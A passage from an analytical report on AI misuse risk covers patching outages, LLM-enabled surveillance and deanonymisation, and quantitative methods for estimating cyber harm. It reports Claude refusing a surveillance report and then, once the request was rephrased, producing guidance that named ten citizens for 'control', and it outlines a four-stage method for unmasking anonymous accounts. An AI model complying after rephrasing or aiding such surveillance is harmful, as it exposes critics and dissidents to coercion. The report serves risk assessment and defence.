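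Kapoor and colleagues' assumption that defenders would keep better access to the best tools has held up fairly well for large companies. In October 2026, Anthropic widened access to its most capable models for verified professionals, with fewer restrictions on security work. Their other assumption, that better models would not much alter the balance between attackers and defenders, looks wrong for now. Models have made finding and exploiting flaws much cheaper but have not sped up repairs by nearly as much.

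### Outages caused by patching

Rushed software repairs can also cause damage. In November 2026, technical failures hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the American aviation authority, among others. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press article, reports that the government and the companies saw no evidence of a cyberattack or a link between the failures. Microsoft said that AI had not caused its outage.

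The failure at the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, does have a connection with AI. On 17 November a network it uses for classified information went offline during what the agency described as scheduled routine maintenance. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said more specifically that staff were patching systems after the PHP alert and some of them did not come back up. If Clayton is right, the discovery of a flaw led to an outage without any attacker exploiting it.

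*Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports warnings from former security officials that pressure to patch quickly can increase the risk of downtime. *Outages keep piling up. Or are we just noticing them more?* (Whittaker, 2026) blames outages on decades of underinvestment and delayed repairs to old systems. The two explanations are compatible, since a neglected system is more likely to fail when someone updates it in a hurry. But failed updates also caused outages before AI could find vulnerabilities, so an estimate of the harm AI adds should include only some of this harm.

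The NSA's case was a side effect of defending against misuse, not misuse itself, because nobody intended harm. In October, companies and governments also took hundreds of websites offline while they installed the PHP patches. An assessment that counted only successful attacks would leave out both of these side effects.

A defender has to weigh the danger of delaying a patch against the danger of installing it untested. Suppose that testing a patch for a week would leave a hospital with a 2 per cent chance of an attack costing $1 million, while installing it untested would carry a 5 per cent chance of an outage costing $100,000. The expected losses are $20,000 from waiting and $5,000 from installing, so the hospital should install the patch at once. If the outage would stop surgery and cost $500,000, the expected loss from installing rises to $25,000, and testing for a week becomes the better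 choice.

AI makes this harder by increasing the number of patches. Anthropic reported in May that the latest release from Palo Alto Networks, a security company, contained more than five times as many patches as usual. If each patch had the same small chance of causing a failure, customers who installed them all could expect more than five times as many failures, even if no attacker used any of the flaws.

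## The AI-augmented surveillance scenario

Stealing a database is only one way to get private records. Governments can often collect them under their own laws or buy them, and employers may own the systems on which their staff write. Most people have had some protection because reading all this material would take too many analysts. In the surveillance scenario, AI removes that protection:

1. An authority or employer already holds data about a large number of people, or can buy it.
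2. A language model reads the data, links records about the same person and summarises them.
3. The model identifies the author of an anonymous account, or flags someone as a suspect or critic.
4. The authority or employer acts against that person, for example by detaining or dismissing them.
5. Courts, leaks and refusals to cooperate fail to stop it.

The bottleneck is the human analysis that the model replaces in the second step.

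### Collecting data and analysing it

Collecting information has long been easier than making sense of it. Carlini writes that telephones let one person listen in on many lines, and the internet let one person at a desk track almost anyone, but someone still had to interpret the results. In 2013, the former contractor Edward Snowden revealed that the NSA was collecting the phone records of millions of Americans, as Bang and Gallagher recount in *Pentagon feud with Anthropic shines light on AI’s role in mass surveillance*. They also report that American agencies buy location and browsing records from data brokers, companies that repackage information from advertising and tracking systems. A 2022 report from the US intelligence director's office found that agencies treated such data as publicly available, so they could analyse it without a warrant.

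Older AI tools already do some of the analysis. Face recognition compares a face in a picture with stored images and returns likely matches. Speech recognition turns a phone call into text that an officer can search. Both work best when the officer already knows which person or word to look for. A language model can also answer an open-ended question, such as which members of a group seem unhappy with its leader, and can draw on messages that never mention the subject directly. A ban on police use of face recognition would not limit this use of language models.

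### The cost of reading a million people's messages

Paying analysts $30 an hour to spend an hour a day monitoring each person would cost $30 million a day for a million people. In that hour, an analyst might read 15,000 words, or about 20,000 tokens. At $0.50 per million tokens, a model could process the same material for one cent per person, or $10,000 a day for all million people.

The price is an assumption, and prices vary widely between models, but the conclusion hardly depends on the exact figure. At $5 per million tokens, the reading would cost $100,000. The price would have to reach $1,500 per million tokens for the model to cost as much as the analysts.

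Real systems do more than read each document once. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent searched the web for the person behind an online profile at a cost of $1 to $4 per profile. At that rate, investigating a million people once would cost $1 million to $4 million, at least a hundred times the price of a single reading but well below the $30 million for an hour of an analyst's time on each.

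The sum also leaves out the cost of obtaining and storing the data, of the model's written output and, above all, of following up on the people it flags. If the model flags one person in a hundred and an analyst spends an hour checking each case, the checking costs $300,000 a day, thirty times as much as the reading. An authority therefore still needs a large staff to check the results, unless it acts on the flags unchecked, which saves that money but leads to more mistakes.

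The baseline of $30 million a day is also unrealistic, because no sensible government would spend $11 billion a year on reading a million people's messages. It would search for keywords and assign analysts to a few suspects, which is cheap too. The uplift therefore comes from reading material that nobody would otherwise have read and finding things in it that a keyword search would miss, rather than from saving $29.99 million a day.

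### Identifying people from what they write

A model can infer personal details about someone who never gives their name. According to Lermen and colleagues, a 2023 study by Staab and colleagues showed that models could infer people's location, occupation and income from their writing with high accuracy. They also cite a 2025 system that extracted such attributes from pseudonymous accounts with 85 to 92 per cent accuracy, though its developers still searched LinkedIn by hand to connect those attributes to real people.

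Lermen and colleagues automated that last step. Their main method has four stages. A model extracts identifying details from a person's posts, and software then searches for profiles with similar details. A model compares the most likely candidates and picks one. Finally, the system estimates its confidence in the match and gives no answer if its confidence is too low.

They measured *recall*, the share of people with a match whom the system correctly identifies, and *precision*, the share of its guesses that are right.

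| Test | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| A web-searching agent identifies 338 users of the forum Hacker News | 67% | 90% |
| A web-searching agent identifies 33 scientists from interview transcripts | 27% | 82% |
| The four-stage method matches 987 LinkedIn profiles with 89,000 Hacker News accounts | 45% | 99% |
| It matches one person's earlier and later comments on Reddit, a discussion site | About 33% | 99% |
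| It matches one person's film discussions in different Reddit communities | 3% | 99% |

An older method, adapted from one that had matched Netflix ratings with public film reviews, found only 0.1 per cent of the matches in the LinkedIn test. In the first test, the agent named 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly. That test cost $1 to $4 per profile, or roughly $1.50 to $6 per correct identification. The researchers say the same work could take a human investigator hours.

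The LinkedIn test starts with a named person and looks for that person's anonymous account among tens of thousands. An employer could try the same thing to find out which of its staff had criticised it online.

These recall figures are probably too high for people who are trying to hide. To be able to check the matches, Lermen and colleagues used Hacker News members who had publicly linked their accounts to LinkedIn, then removed names, links and other direct identifiers. People who link their accounts publicly may never have cared much about anonymity. The scientists' transcripts were a more realistic test, but the researchers had to judge those matches themselves and could not fully verify them. They also cite a study in which even the best models struggled to identify people in anonymised court decisions.

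People who write more are much easier to identify. In the film test, at 90 per cent precision, the system matched 3.1 per cent of people who had mentioned only one film in both places, but 48.1 per cent of those who had mentioned ten or more. A single anonymous post may still be fairly safe, but an account with years of comments is much less safe.

Most of the tests also guaranteed that each person had a match, which a real investigator could not assume. Lermen and colleagues estimated that if only one person in 10,000 had a match, a simpler version of the method would still find about 9 per cent of the matches at 90 per cent precision. The third step of the scenario is therefore well supported for people who write a lot online, even though most anonymous users might escape any one search.

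### Surveillance by governments

Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse describes several governments and contractors that used Claude for surveillance.

| Actor | Data | What Claude did | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultant for Mali's state intelligence service | Calls, texts and records from about 25 million SIM cards | Designed and wrote most of the software | The service runs the platform on its own computers |
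| Two units linked to Iranian security agencies | 155,216 tweets and users' identities from social networks | Analysed the tweets and built tools to collect identities | The analysis named 39 opposition and diaspora accounts |
| Chinese religious affairs intelligence desk | Posts and documents about Catholic, Tibetan, Falun Gong and Taiwanese Christian figures | Wrote files noting scandals and other possible leverage | One office produces thousands of investigations a month |
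| Accounts linked to Chinese police and state security | Social media posts and a government database | Wrote daily reports and advice on suppressing dissent | One document named ten private citizens for "control" |
| China-aligned operation against Uyghurs in Syria | Messages from over 100 WhatsApp groups | Profiled possible informants and wrote to them in Syrian Arabic | Attempted recruitment |
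| Commercial surveillance vendor | Social media posts from Iran and the Gulf | Sorted people by location, social group and politics | Still a pilot when Anthropic banned the account |

The Chinese religious affairs desk fits the scenario most closely. Anthropic says the unit once had many teams of analysts and now has a single office with an AI assistant. That is direct evidence that a model can replace analysts, though the number of investigations doesn't show how many were accurate or led anyone to act.

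In Mali, AI mostly replaced engineering labour. Claude helped one consultant build a system that would otherwise have needed a team of programmers, but it didn't read the intercepted messages. The platform combines older techniques, such as recognising a voice across different SIM cards, with a language model that writes a file on any phone number an officer enters. The operator of the Syrian operation spoke no Arabic and relied on Claude to translate replies as they arrived. An estimate based only on the hours analysts spend reading would miss both kinds of uplift.

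Less detail is available about the United States. In *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), the ACLU and the Center for Democracy and Technology asked a court to consider their brief on the subject. The brief cites press reports that the State Department planned to use AI to revoke the visas of foreign students who appeared "pro-Hamas", and that the Border Patrol monitors drivers and detains those with "suspicious" travel patterns. It also cites a report that Homeland Security used an AI tool to analyse the social media of citizens and refugees. Some of these systems may not use language models, so the reports are better evidence that a democracy acts on automated analysis than that the newest AI has made this more common.

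The evidence is weakest for the fourth step. The US State Department and Human Rights Watch have documented detentions and abductions of opposition figures and journalists by Mali's security services, but Anthropic doesn't report that the new platform led to any of them. It doesn't report what happened to the ten Chinese citizens either. As with the influence operations, Anthropic usually could not see what happened outside its service. It also has an interest in showing that its monitoring works.

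### False positives as a deterrent

A common objection to the scenario is that models make too many mistakes for mass surveillance to be useful. Even an accurate system produces mostly false alarms when its targets are rare. In a city of a million people where 100 are planning violence, a system that identifies 90 of them and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others would flag about 1,090 people, 92 per cent of them innocent.

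Carlini replies, "do you think they care?" Courts already use biased software to help decide who gets bail, and Google reported a father to the police after its software misclassified photographs he had taken of his child for a doctor. The ACLU and CDT brief cites a Washington Post investigation into police who ignored standards after face recognition matches. In each case, the organisation kept using a system that made mistakes, and most of the harm fell on other people.

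False positives deter an actor that has to follow up each case or answer for it in court, but they do little to deter other actors. A police force that has to investigate all 1,090 people would spend most of its effort on the innocent and might well give up the system. A ministry that only refuses them passports would lose almost nothing from the errors. If it wants to frighten people out of criticising the government, some arbitrary punishment may even help.

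Actors who do care about mistakes can reduce them. In the LinkedIn test, requiring 99 per cent precision instead of 90 lowered recall only from 54 to 45 per cent. This works for identifying people because each guess is either right or wrong, and the system's confidence predicts fairly well whether it is right. It may not work for predicting disloyalty or violence, where the authority may never learn whether a prediction was right.

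Accuracy would not protect people either. Carlini points out that almost everyone breaks some law, perhaps by speeding or leaving a coffee cup in a park, and that most of these laws go unenforced because police time is expensive. A system that monitored everyone could find a real offence by nearly anyone. Officials could then choose whom to punish without making a false charge.

### Staff who refuse or leak

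Carlini also argues that human analysts are a safeguard because they may find the work wrong and refuse to do it or tell the press, as Snowden did. But a leak usually comes after the surveillance has started, and the former size of China's religious affairs unit suggests that the state had little trouble finding people to do the work.

The safeguard depends partly on how many people know. If each of 100 analysts independently has a 1 per cent chance of leaking in a given year, the chance that at least one will is 63 per cent. With two analysts, it is about 2 per cent. The true rate is unknown and would differ between countries, but replacing a department with one office makes a leak less likely even if the remaining staff are no more loyal. In Mali, a single consultant did most of the engineering, so very few people could have objected.

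The model might refuse instead. Claude declined several requests from the operation in Syria, including one for covert interrogation, and explicit profiling requests from the Iranian units, but it complied with many of their requests for surveillance software. It also refused to write a weekly "stability maintenance" report for one Chinese user, then produced the guidance naming ten citizens after the user rephrased the request. Claude raised no objections to another user's requests over many sessions.

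Better training could prevent some of this, but Lermen and colleagues are pessimistic about detecting attempts to identify people, because their method consists of ordinary-looking tasks such as summarising a profile and ranking search results.

But an AI company can observe what happens on its service and has no loyalty to the government using it. Anthropic banned all these accounts and published what it found, much as a leaker might have done. This safeguard disappears when a government runs a model on its own machines. The Malian platform already used local models, so banning the consultant stopped further help with the software but did not affect the surveillance.

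### The dispute over domestic surveillance

The cases from Mali, Iran and China all broke Anthropic's rules. In 2026 the company also disagreed with the US government over what those rules should be. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered in January that the Department of Defense's AI contracts permit "any lawful use". The department, which the administration now calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree.

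In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive supported lawful foreign intelligence work but insisted on two exceptions, mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons (Amodei, 2026). He argued that some mass surveillance is legal only because the law has not caught up with AI. His example was the scattered records that agencies buy, which AI can assemble into a picture of a person's whole life.

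Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, as saying that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal. In *Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears* (2026), Owen Daniels of Georgetown University says such surveillance "seems unlikely" given the restrictions in American law. Guariglia, who studies surveillance and policing, is more concerned that the government can already buy commercial data and combine it with records from many of its branches.

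Both sides may have been sincere but meant different things by "mass surveillance". Bang and Gallagher cite a New York Times report that Anthropic agreed to let the NSA use Claude on classified material collected under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, but refused to allow the collection and analysis of bulk commercial data on Americans. If the Pentagon considers that analysis lawful intelligence work rather than mass surveillance, its denial is consistent with wanting permission to do it. The dispute was about what a contract would allow, so it is not evidence that the Pentagon has used Claude in this way.

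In March, Hegseth declared Claude a supply chain risk and the department ordered its removal within 180 days. Anthropic challenged two designations in court. In August, a judge in California set one aside as "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, under a broader law.

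The appeals court majority in Washington held that Anthropic's ability to change how Claude works was a risk the law covers. Bot Mutiny quotes the judges as writing that the legal definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, adds that the court said Claude's restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing tasks that government users requested. The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, thought the law was aimed at sabotage and deception, not at a contractor that openly enforces its terms. She warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the government's demands or risk the same label.

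On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In late November, Morse (2026) thought the court would probably agree, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*

A supplier that refuses can be replaced, as an analyst can. Anthropic could withhold its model and draw public attention to the issue, but it could not stop the department from using another company's. If Henderson is right, the ruling also gives the next company more to lose by refusing. The September judgment concerned supply chains, fair procedure and free speech, so it did not settle whether agencies may use AI to analyse bulk data on Americans.

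### Lawful surveillance and the word "misuse"

Whether surveillance counts as misuse depends a great deal on the definition.

| Question | Mali's interception platform | Chinese "control" guidance | American analysis of bought data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it lawful where it happens? | Its designer meant to avoid a court-order requirement | It appears to be official security work | Largely, according to Amodei and to ACLU and CDT |
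| Is it against the developer's intent? | Yes | Yes | It depends on the contract |
| Does it harm people? | It gives a service accused of abductions access to private communications | It names people for coercive measures | It depends on what agencies look for and what they do next |

If misuse meant only illegal use, an authoritarian government could avoid the label by changing its laws. Shah and colleagues use a narrower definition, which requires the user to act against the developer's intent. Under that definition, analysing the same American data would be misuse if the model's developer forbade it, but not if the user chose a rival's model sold for all lawful purposes, even though the effect on the people being analysed would be identical.

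Defining misuse by deliberate harm to others avoids both problems but is too broad if every harm counts, since an investigation that sends a murderer to prison harms the murderer. Bang and Gallagher note that bought data can help agencies find terrorists and criminals, and that government task forces have warned for decades against neglecting such sources. The definition therefore needs a standard for when harm is unjustified. Reasonable tests include whether the authority had grounds to suspect the person beforehand, whether someone independent approved the search, and whether the person can discover and challenge a mistake. Searching one suspect's messages with a warrant could pass all three tests, while ranking a whole population by its political opinions would fail at least the first.

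People will still disagree about whether cases in between count as misuse, such as a search of every traveller's location history for signs of smuggling. An analyst can estimate how many people the search would flag, how many of those flags would be wrong, and what would happen to the people flagged without settling that question. But the search's legality does affect which safeguards are available, because a court can stop an agency that breaks the law. The ACLU and CDT argue that existing American law doesn't prevent agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a warrant or court order to obtain. If they are right, a court may have no legal grounds to stop a search that uses purchased data.

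New legislation could change that. Until then, much depends on what AI companies agree to sell. Senator Ron Wyden wrote to Anthropic and three of its rivals in March to ask whether they prohibit government customers from analysing commercial location and browsing data.

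## Turning a scenario into an estimate of harm

A scenario can be right about every step and still leave open whether the harm is large enough to matter. For crimes that many people attempt many times a year, such as fraud and ransomware, the usual estimate multiplies four quantities:

$$\text{annual expected harm} = \text{actors} \times \text{attempts per actor} \times P(\text{success}) \times \text{damage per success}$$

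The probability of success is also a product, with one term for each step the attacker has to complete:

$$P(\text{success}) = P(s_1) \times P(s_2 \mid s_1) \times P(s_3 \mid s_1, s_2) \times \cdots$$

Suppose 100 gangs each attack 20 companies a year, and each successful attack costs the victim $200,000 (all figures here are invented). AI then attracts 50 more gangs, lets every gang make ten more attempts a year, and makes the middle step of the attack easier.

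| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 100 | 150 |
| Attempts per gang | 20 | 30 |
| Probability of success | 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.10 | 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.15 |
| Damage per success | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Annual expected harm | $40 million | $135 million |

Three of the quantities have each risen by half, which multiplies the total by about 3.4 (1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5). The total rises from $40 million to $135 million a year, so the marginal risk is $95 million a year. An analyst who tested only how well the model performs the middle step would have estimated the new total at $60 million.

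Each step's probability has to be conditional on success at the earlier steps, because success at one step is evidence about the next. Suppose half of all companies have weak security, and an attacker has a 90 per cent chance of getting into one of them and then a 90 per cent chance of taking control of its network. At the other half, both chances are 10 per cent. The average chance of success at each step is 50 per cent, and multiplying the two averages gives 25 per cent. But most attackers who get in have found a weakly defended company, where the second step is easy too. Attackers who get in therefore take control 82 per cent of the time, which makes the true success rate for both steps 41 per cent.

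The other factors can be correlated as well. If half the gangs make 10 attempts a year with a 5 per cent success rate, and the rest make 30 attempts with a 15 per cent success rate, the averages are still 20 attempts and 10 per cent. But the gangs now average 2.5 successes a year rather than two, which raises the expected harm without AI from $40 million to $50 million.

### SaferAI's method

Murray and colleagues work at SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in AI risk management. Their method has six steps, which SaferAI and its collaborators applied to nine kinds of cyberattack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*:

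1. Choose a representative set of scenarios from the possible combinations of attacker, target and attack.
2. Break each scenario down into the four factors, and the attack into its necessary steps, using the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue.
3. Estimate the baseline value of every factor, mostly from data that predate criminals' widespread use of AI.
4. Choose benchmarks that indicate how capable an AI system is.
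5. Ask experts how each factor would change if attackers had an AI system that could complete benchmark tasks of a given difficulty.
6. Combine the answers into a range of possible annual losses.

SaferAI's researchers considered about two dozen benchmarks and kept two, Cybench and BountyBench. Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench has 40 real vulnerabilities from programmes that pay people to report flaws. Neither tests whether a model can deceive someone, so even the phishing estimates depend on scores for technical hacking.

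Nobody has data linking a benchmark score to the number of ransomware gangs. The researchers therefore used *expert elicitation*, a structured way to get numerical estimates and their uncertainty from specialists. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts they approached agreed to take part. For each question, each expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two values. The experts then discussed their reasoning in an online workshop led by superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, and answered again on their own. This is a variant of the Delphi method, in which experts revise their answers after seeing one another's reasoning.

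The process is slow. One scenario, in which an experienced gang attacks a small company with ransomware, required 50 sets of estimates from each expert. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answer as five imaginary cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds. A human expert checked the answers for implausible values.

A Monte Carlo simulation combined the estimates. In each run, a computer draws a random value for each factor from the range an expert considers plausible, then multiplies the values and records the result. After many runs, the distribution of results shows both the average total and how uncertain the total is. All the values in a run come from the same expert, so the simulation never combines one expert's high estimate of the number of gangs with another's low estimate of the damage.

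### What the nine models showed

SaferAI grades attackers from 1 (amateurs) to 5 (the most capable states). Expected losses rose in seven of the nine scenarios when attackers had the best AI of late 2025.

| Attacker's level | Attack | Expected losses with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Phishing and fraudulent business email | Higher (the largest rise) |
| 2 | Data theft using bought passwords | Higher |
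| 2 | Phishing to steal passwords for resale | Higher |
| 3 | Flooding a company's systems with traffic | Higher |
| 3 | Ransomware against a small company | Higher |
| 3 | Ransomware against a large company | Lower |
| 4 | Sabotage of a small infrastructure site | Higher |
| 4 | Sabotage of a large infrastructure site | Higher |
| 5 | Espionage | Lower |

The simulated experts explained the two falls by suggesting that AI tools would mislead or slow down skilled attackers. But there is also a statistical cause. For quantities such as damage, SaferAI used a distribution with this mean:

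$$\text{mean} = \frac{\text{lowest} + 4 \times \text{most likely} + \text{highest}}{6}$$

Suppose the damage from an attack lies between nothing and $20 million and is most likely to be $1 million, which gives a mean of $4 million. If a simulated expert keeps the most likely value but lowers the maximum to $5 million, the mean drops to $1.5 million, although the typical attack is no less damaging. The researchers noticed the simulated experts often narrowing the range in this way. The two falls are therefore weak evidence that AI hinders anyone, and the same narrowing may have made some of the rises too small.

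No single factor accounted for most of the increases, and the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor. The second finding is surprising for phishing, since the field experiment at a German university found that a model's main advantage was the ability to send many more emails. The simulated experts thought the risk of arrest and a lack of infrastructure would limit the number of attempts.

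On the one scenario that humans also estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 per cent of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 per cent lower. These differences can compound because three of the four factors in the formula are quantities. If all three were 70 per cent lower, the total would be 37 times smaller. The actual gap was smaller than that, but the humans' estimates of how much AI would increase losses were in some cases more than ten times the simulated experts'.

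It isn't clear whether the human experts or the simulated ones were closer to the truth. One human expert's estimate for attackers with AI was a third of the baseline the expert was supposed to adjust, and another expert gave the same answer for every level of AI capability. The simulated experts sometimes predicted less harm from a more capable model.

The researchers advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers and consider them more useful for comparisons, such as working out which defences to improve first. The numbers are also out of date because they reflect the best AI of late 2025, which could complete about 55 per cent of the Cybench tasks and 12.5 per cent of those in BountyBench. Today's leading models are probably closer to the study's other setting, where AI can complete every task in both benchmarks and expected losses are much higher.

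### A narrower estimate for computer worms

Attacks that happen only once in several years need a different calculation, because there is no steady number of attempts to count. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) examines worms, which are malicious programs that spread between computers by themselves. It estimates that WannaCry and NotPetya, two worms that encrypted files around the world in 2017, caused about $1 billion and $10 billion of damage, respectively. Worst-case versions might have caused around $100 billion.

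Both worms used exploits that had leaked from the NSA. Halstead and Righetti, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, call these "elite exploits". Such exploits require no action by the victim, give the attacker a high level of control, and work on more than ten million systems. Individual hackers regularly released worms until about 2005, so some people are evidently willing to do it. Better security has since made it much harder, and the researchers regard developing an elite exploit as the main remaining obstacle.

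They then asked how much the damage would rise if AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled lone hackers to develop an elite exploit in three months of full-time work. By default, they assumed that anyone could download the model and that it had no safeguards. The answer therefore depends on these assumptions and is not a forecast of how much damage AI will cause.

For each of five classes of attacker, they multiplied the probability of being able to launch a damaging worm by the probability that someone in the class would be willing to. If the product for class *i* is *p<sub>i</sub>*, and the classes act independently, the chance of at least one attack in a year is

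$$P(\text{attack}) = 1 - \prod_i (1 - p_i)$$

If three classes of attacker have probabilities of 5, 10 and 20 per cent, the chance of at least one attack in a year is 1 − 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80, or about 32 per cent. Adding the three would give 35 per cent, which is too high because it counts years with more than one attacker more than once. Multiplying the 32 per cent by the damage from an attack gives the expected harm. The calculation covers only the first attack, because that attack might prompt better security or inspire imitators, and the researchers had no good way to model either effect.

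They compared these results with the historical record and with direct answers from a survey of experts and superforecasters.

| Method | Without further AI progress | With AI that can help develop elite exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Historical record, 2009–2025 | About $1 billion a year | Not applicable |
| Capability × willingness × damage | Varies by group | Roughly $1–10 billion a year more |
| Chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026, median expert | About 12% | 41% |
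| The same, median superforecaster | About 5% | 15% |
| Expected damage from all such worms in 2026, median expert | $15 billion | $67 billion |
| The same, median superforecaster | $10 billion | $33 billion |

The survey was small. Its first round had 13 superforecasters and eight experts, whom the researchers chose partly because they were easy to reach, and only four experts took part in the second. Participants could not discuss their answers with one another.

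Both groups thought the capability would multiply the danger by about three to five, but their baseline estimates of total damage look too high. Halstead and Righetti find these baselines implausible because they are at least ten times what the record suggests. Extreme outcomes may be part of the reason. The median expert gave a 0.095 per cent chance to damage of between $1 trillion and $10 trillion, which alone adds between about $1 billion and $9.5 billion to the expected annual loss. The total depends heavily on whether people put such a chance at one in a thousand or one in ten thousand, and few can reliably tell the two apart.

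Splitting the estimate into parts also showed that the groups disagreed about who would cause the damage, even though their totals were roughly the same. They especially disagreed about how willing states would be to release worms and how capable mid-level criminal groups are. This matters to a government deciding whether to focus on deterring states or stopping criminals.

The survey took place before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The median respondent in each group expected the capability in 2029 or later, which now looks too late to Halstead and Righetti. They find it hard to rule out that a model as capable as Mythos would already meet their test if it were freely available without safeguards.

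### Updating a phishing estimate

When a major new model is released, analysts need to revise their earlier estimates, preferably without starting again. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes using Bayesian networks for this. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which each node is an uncertain quantity and arrows show which quantities depend on which. Each node has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of the nodes that point to it. When analysts learn something about one node, they can recalculate the probabilities of the others.

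The German phishing experiment provides enough figures for a very small network. There was public information about 52 per cent of the staff, and the click rates were 10 per cent for personalised emails and 3.9 per cent for generic ones. If an attacker personalises whenever there is information to use, the overall click rate is

$$0.52 \times 0.10 + 0.48 \times 0.039 \approx 0.071$$

or about 7 per cent. The network also works backwards. Given that an employee has clicked, the chance that there was public information about them is 0.052 divided by 0.071, or about 73 per cent. If a better model raised the click rate for personalised emails to 15 per cent, the analyst would change one number and get a new overall rate of nearly 10 per cent.

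Jackson and colleagues' phishing case study covers many factors, including realistic writing, automated attack infrastructure, the volume of messages and defences that use AI. They divide the threat into measurable variables so that evidence from benchmarks, attempts to break a model's safeguards, and other tests can be combined into a single estimate. They aim to help set risk thresholds but don't propose a definitive one.

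SaferAI also represents its scenarios as Bayesian networks, but simpler ones. Its networks give the overall chance that an attack succeeds, but an analyst can't use them to work out the chance of one step from the outcome of another. This simplification saves the experts from estimating many more probabilities. In a fuller network, the number of probabilities a node needs doubles with each yes-or-no cause, so a node with three causes needs eight and one with ten needs 1,024.

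### Asking for the total instead

Critics of these risk models argue that experts might give better estimates if asked directly for the total damage. An expert who thinks about the total can allow for effects that the formula omits. For example, more criminals take up an attack when it is profitable, companies spend more on security after heavy losses, and governments might intervene after a very damaging year. The expert can also use everything they know about a new AI model, not only its score on two benchmarks. If experts agree about each step but disagree about the total, multiplying the steps hides their disagreement behind a structure the modeller chose.

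Supporters of the models reply that experts find narrow questions easier, and that two people who give different totals may have different attacks in mind. People defending against an attack also can't learn from a single total at which step to strengthen their defenses. The models' supporters accept that treating the factors as independent is a serious limitation, and they have not tested whether their approach gives more accurate totals.

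Halstead and Righetti cite evidence that breaking a question into parts makes estimates more accurate in some cases, but that simple models often match or beat complex ones, especially when data are scarce. Their own survey suggests that the wording of a direct question matters a great deal. Respondents gave baseline answers roughly consistent with history when asked for the chance of a single worm that causes at least $10 billion of damage, but the same people gave totals about ten times too high when asked about the damage from all worms. A direct question may therefore work best when it concerns one well-defined event.

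The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading forecasters to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that kills more than 100,000 people, and how that chance would change if language models passed certain tests. The estimated change is a measure of uplift that doesn't require modeling each step of the scenario.

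An analyst can also use each method to check the other. If the formula gives $135 million and the experts say $500 million, the analyst can ask the experts why their estimate is higher. They might expect more gangs to take part, which would mean the formula's number of actors is too low. Or they might be thinking of a kind of attack that the scenario doesn't cover, which calls for another scenario rather than a larger number in this one.

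### Rating broad categories of risk

Direct questions become much harder to interpret when they cover a whole category of harm. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham et al., 2026) asked 272 AI experts to rate 24 risks in a three-round Delphi study in late 2025. The categories included false information, cyberattacks and weapons, concentration of power, and environmental harm. The experts estimated the probability of five levels of harm for each category over the next five years. The highest level, "catastrophic", included more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy.

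The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of causing catastrophic harm if governments and companies carried on as they were. The average estimate was 21.5 per cent for AI systems with dangerous capabilities and 16.6 per cent for competition between AI developers or states. Even with practical safeguards, the estimate for every risk was at least 5 per cent.

These figures can't be combined like the steps of a scenario, because the categories overlap. An AI system that helped someone build a biological weapon could count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities, and competition between developers might have made the system unsafe. If 18 risks each had an independent 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe over five years, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85 per cent. With complete overlap, it could be as low as the 21.5 per cent for the highest-rated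 category.

The outcomes also differ greatly in severity. American agencies value preventing one death at roughly $10 million, which puts a million deaths at about $10 trillion, a hundred times the financial threshold. A worst-case worm could come close to the financial threshold without killing anyone. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds may not be equivalent and that experts may have imagined different paths to catastrophe. They describe the results as a summary of what experts believe, not as measured frequencies.

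Both futures the experts considered include AI, so comparing them gives an estimate of what safeguards would achieve, not of what AI adds to existing harm. The survey is still useful for deciding which areas deserve closer study, and it covers slow, diffuse harms such as unemployment, which Murray and colleagues do not claim their method works for. To reduce the 21.5 per cent, a company would need to find out which events the experts had in mind.

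### Fixed defences and missing checks

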